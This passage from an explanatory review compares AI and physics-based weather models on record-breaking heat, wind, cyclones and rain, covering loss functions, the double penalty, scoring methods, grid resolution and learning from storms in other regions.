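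The networks' scores may be somewhat too good. The researchers assigned calendar days at random to training and testing, so a two-day storm could appear in both. They also combined the test data with the data used to decide when to stop training. Both kinds of network had these advantages, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their scores.

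## Global weather models and record-breaking events

Baggio and Muzy's networks learned much about strong winds from ordinary days, but their training data also included strong winds. A record-breaking event is a harder test, because nothing as extreme happened at that place during the training years. The largest tests on such events use global weather models. These neural networks take the state of the whole atmosphere, forecast it a few hours ahead, and repeat this until they reach ten days or more. Most of them learned from the ERA5 reconstruction of past weather.

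A model that under-forecasts a record-breaking event may have been trained toward the wrong target, on data too coarse to show the event, or without any comparable event to learn from. A new loss changes only the target. Most published comparisons are between whole systems, so they cannot show which of these causes was responsible.

### A storm in the wrong place

Suppose 40 mm of rain will fall on one of two neighbouring map squares, each equally likely, and none on the other. The table gives the total squared error of three forecasts.

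| Forecast | Storm hits the first square | Storm hits the second square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 mm in the first square only | 0 | 3,200 | 1,600 |
| No rain in either | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 20 mm in both | 800 | 800 | 800 |

When the sharp forecast puts the storm in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a storm that didn't occur. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. The blurred forecast has the lowest average squared error because it predicts the mean, 20 mm, in both squares, but it would never trigger a warning set at 30 mm.

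*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, which an earlier section cited for the size of this damping, also offers a remedy. The researchers, at Canada's environment ministry, split each weather map into waves of different lengths, much as one can split a sound into pitches. If the observed waves of some length have amplitude 1, the forecast waves have amplitude a, and the correlation between them is ρ, then

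squared error = (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − ρ).

The first term charges for waves of the wrong size and the second for waves in the wrong place. A model can reduce the second term simply by shrinking its waves. The modified loss removes that option:

modified loss = (1 − a)² + 2 max(a², 1)(1 − ρ).

The next table shows both losses for a correlation of 0.6.

| Size of forecast waves | Squared error | Modified loss |
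|---|---|---|
| 0 (no waves) | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.6 | **0.64** | 0.96 |
| 1 (as observed) | 0.80 | **0.80** |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Squared error is again lowest for damped waves, whereas the modified loss is lowest for waves at full size. ExtremeCast's asymmetric loss also raised amplitudes, but it did so by penalising underestimates of extremes more than overestimates.

The researchers used the new loss to continue training a published version of GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model originally trained on squared error. This took about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a model of that size from scratch. The published version was trained on the same data, so the two models differ only in the loss and the extra training.

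In tests on 2022, the original model's five-day forecasts had lost at least a quarter of the energy in waves shorter than about 1,250 km. The training loss caused this blur, not the grid, whose points are only a quarter of a degree apart. The retrained model kept nearly all of this energy, and its main fault was too much fine detail at wavelengths below about 160 km. The paper reports the two lengths as an improvement in effective resolution from 1,250 to 160 km, but the first marks where the original model had too little energy and the second where the retrained model had too much.

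The original model made tropical cyclones from June to September 2022 too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained model's cyclones were as strong as those in the analysis it learned from, which are themselves slightly too weak. The two models had equivalent position errors. In forecasts made five days before Hurricane Ian's peak, both placed it within about 125 km of its true position, but the original model made it unrealistically weak. Training with squared error blurs the winds that steer a cyclone very little, because they extend over thousands of kilometres, but it blurs the much smaller features that determine a cyclone's strength more.

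Extreme surface winds also became more realistic. Extremes of temperature already were, so the double penalty explains missed storms better than missed heat.

A model trained with the modified loss no longer forecasts the mean, so its squared error at any one place can be higher (0.80 against 0.64 in the table). Each forecast is one plausible weather map without a probability, so a user with a cost-loss ratio of 10% would still need many such maps to decide whether to act.

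### Record heat, cold and wind

As deep-learning weather models were emerging, Olivetti and Messori (2024) warned in their review, *Advances and prospects of deep learning for medium-range extreme weather forecasting*, that the models might struggle at the edge of their training data and beyond. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of that concern in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, comparing GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the Chinese model FuXi with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast from the European weather centre's physics-based model.

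In the study, a record is any value more extreme than all ERA5 values from 1979–2017 at the same grid point and in the same calendar month. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. Heat records occurred in about one of every 1,100 cases tested, close to the one in 1,000 rate at which outcomes should exceed a P99.9 forecast.

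Over 2020 as a whole, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days. The results for 2018 were the same. The AI models also forecast too few records.

The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have a soft cap near the most extreme value they saw in training. In the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement of the study, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advises against relying solely on AI for high-risk uses.

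However, growing errors are also what the forecaster's dilemma would produce. Suppose two forecasts have the same correlation of 0.95 with the observed temperature. One varies as much as the weather does, as a physics-based forecast roughly should. The other varies 95% as much, which minimises squared error. If temperatures follow a bell curve, the forecasts will on average be:

| Observed temperature | Forecast with full variability | Forecast that minimises squared error |
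|---|---|---|
| 10°C above normal | 9.5°C above | 9.0°C above |
| 15°C above normal | 14.3°C above | 13.5°C above |
| 20°C above normal | 19.0°C above | 18.1°C above |

The damped forecast falls short by about twice as much as the other forecast, and its shortfall grows linearly, but the two contain exactly the same information because dividing the damped forecast by 0.95 gives the other. Steadily growing errors are therefore not enough to prove a cap. With a hard cap, the error would grow by a full degree for every extra degree of heat, compared with about a tenth of a degree here.

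Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and ran two further tests. In one, they shifted each model's forecasts by a common number of local standard deviations and compared the models at equal hit rates. HRES had fewer false alarms among its record forecasts at every hit rate. In the other, they kept only the cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. These tests are stronger evidence for the physics-based model than the errors on observed records, because a model cannot do better on them merely by forecasting higher values.

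The main comparison has a weakness because the models were tested on different sets of records. Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the European centre's own analysis, a common practice that avoids penalising either side for differences between the data sets. HRES also outperformed the operational AI models when they scored both against the centre's analysis. The models differ in their equations, grids, starting data and targets, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss.

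### The same forecasts scored differently

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) changed how the models were scored without changing the models. For each place and lead time, they turned every single-number forecast into a distribution of outcomes, requiring only that a higher forecast lead to a higher distribution. This extends the merging method behind the quantile reliability diagram from one percentile to all of them. If a forecast of 30°C is usually followed by 33°C, the method corrects the bias. They then scored the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS, which penalizes both false alarms and misses.

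On 2020 data, GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every lead time and variable tested, including sea-level pressure and daily rain. For values above the 99th percentile, FuXi was the best model in 28% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26% and HRES in 19%.

These scores measure what a forecast could achieve after an ideal correction. Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same year they scored, with only 702 forecasts per place and lead time, and most places had no record in some variables. The results at record level are therefore optimistic for every model. When they fitted the correction on 2018–2019 and applied it to 2020, the ranking of Pangu-Weather and HRES largely held at the 1st and 99th percentiles. They also averaged all forecasts to a coarse 1.5-degree grid, which may have removed more useful detail from some models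 than from others.

They also describe a parallel study of records in 2022, in which all the models started from the same analysis and were evaluated against the same observations. HRES forecasts contained the most information about records at short lead times, but not consistently at longer ones. On a threshold loss for the mean, HRES did worst at longer lead times because it raised too many false alarms, whereas the AI models mostly missed records. Biegert and colleagues attribute the changes in ranking mainly to miscalibration, which a forecaster can correct, and less to an inability to tell dangerous days from ordinary ones.

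The physics-based model's forecasts therefore probably did contain more information about records in the first few days, but much of its lead at longer range came from issuing higher forecasts.

### Forecasting the whole distribution

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of different targets by comparing ensembles with ensembles. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, they tested forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The two AI ensembles were WeatherNext 2, also known as FGN, which Google DeepMind trained on the CRPS, and WeatherGen, the operational version of DeepMind's GenCast. WeatherGen is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a weather map remains. Diffusion models are trained on squared error, but the error is in estimating the noise, so they learn to produce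 samples from the distribution instead of predicting its mean.

The baselines were the European centre's physics-based ensemble and a version of it that the researchers corrected with EMOS, assuming a normal distribution. The table covers records, meaning values above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. The first two columns of figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last gives the range over all lead times.

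| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble | Observed records per forecast record | Records above every ensemble member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Physics, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Physics, raw | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |

The third column counts only observed records, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it. The corrected physics ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast almost 40% more records than occurred. In the first two columns, which count every day, both AI ensembles detected records better than the physics-based ones and issued nearly correct probabilities for them. The excess beyond each threshold was also close to what the AI ensembles forecast, so they passed both parts of the tail calibration check.

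This is the best evidence so far that a global model can be reliable on record heat, but the ranking of models depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European centre's analysis, which the operational AI models had also trained on. That analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Against ERA5, the AI models were no longer consistently better, and the raw physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead.

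Thermometer readings are a more independent check than the maps. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. WeatherGen improved on it by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those on the maps.

The results do not show how much of the gain came from the CRPS. WeatherGen did nearly as well with a different loss, and both AI models differ from the physics model in almost every other way. The most likely common cause of their gains is that both learned a distribution instead of a mean. Wessel and colleagues also studied only one variable in one year. They leave open how such models perform on cyclones and extreme rain beyond the historical record, for which one year of data is too small a sample.

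### What a coarse grid hides

At the weather stations, about half of all heat records were above every member of the two AI ensembles, and 62–63% were above every member of the physics ensemble. Those shares are much higher than on the maps, probably because a grid cell about 25 km wide has the same temperature for a valley and the hill beside it. No choice of loss can recover such differences if they are missing from the data. Najafi and colleagues suspected that their 25 km inputs for Florida had the same limit.

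Kocsis and Baran's comparison of station winds, described in the first section, illustrates the limit for AIFS-CRPS, the European centre's CRPS-trained ensemble. Its grid points are about 30 km apart, against 9 km for the physics-based ensemble. Its raw forecasts had a CRPS about 4% worse than the physics ensemble's, and a higher quantile loss at P90 and P95 at every lead time. Both raw ensembles were far too narrow, AIFS-CRPS more so. Training on a proper score had made it good at forecasting smooth maps, which differ from the wind measured at a mast.

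Kocsis and Baran then corrected both ensembles using the previous 60 days of observations. With EMOS, the physics-based forecasts kept a significant lead in CRPS only on the first four days and day 15. Most of the original gap was therefore systematic local error, which a simple correction can remove, but correction cannot restore a gust front that is too small for the model's grid to resolve.

The test covers 79 days in the autumn of 2025, before the European centre upgraded both systems in May 2026. Its quantile scores include calm days, so they are weak evidence about storms. The AI models' lead on heat may have narrowed since 2022, because the physics ensemble they beat that year had a coarser grid than the one that beat AIFS-CRPS on raw winds in 2025.

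### Storms learned from other regions

A model with a suitable loss and a fine grid may still lack examples of extreme events. In *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues changed only the training data of FourCastNet, a global model. They removed all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and tested the model on storms of Category 5, the strongest class. The model could not forecast them accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model still forecast strong storms there, though less well than a model trained on all the data.

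Translocation is learning from strong events elsewhere, and extrapolation is going beyond the weaker events a model has seen. In October 2026, the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth drew attention to translocation in *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The Chicago researchers' best-known case is the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024.

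*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examines an event in which 60 mm of rain fell in twelve hours, averaged over a square of 100 by 100 km. The maximum for that area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast forecast 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. FuXi got the timing and place right five days ahead but forecast less than 33 mm. The European centre's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately.

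GraphCast was trained on squared error, yet its rain forecast for Dubai was not capped at the local record. Sun and colleagues found many storms of the same type in the training data, between 20 and 50 degrees north, with as much rain or more. The northward transport of moisture was unprecedented for Dubai but not for those latitudes. The researchers also found that inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific influenced the forecast. GraphCast could therefore have learned about Dubai's rain from storms in other regions, but proving that it did would require retraining it without those storms, which they considered too expensive.

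Sun and colleagues found no evidence of extrapolation. GraphCast made poor forecasts of the five strongest rainstorms of the same type in 2020–2023, including one that hit Florida in December 2023. Each brought more than 90 mm of rain in twelve hours. They attribute the poor forecasts to the scarcity of such events and to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones. The forecaster's dilemma applies to these five storms too, because choosing events for their severity biases the evaluation against the model, but this bias doesn't undermine the successful forecast in Dubai.

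Translocation may also explain why the AI ensembles did so well on heat. A temperature that breaks the July record in London is ordinary in Madrid, so the training data include thousands of such afternoons, although in a different climate. A cyclone stronger than any on Earth during the training years has no counterpart in the data. Zhang and colleagues expect probabilistic models to face the same difficulty, because these models learn from the same historical data.

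One remedy is to simulate the missing events. Najafi and colleagues' artificial storms helped in Florida but hurt in California. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) used one AI model to generate about 15,000 years of weather and trained another on it. This improved forecasts several weeks ahead, but they did not test the method on extremes. The first model learned from the historical record, so its worst storms may be no more trustworthy than the forecasts they are meant to improve. Physics-based climate models can produce stronger storms, and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding these to the training data.
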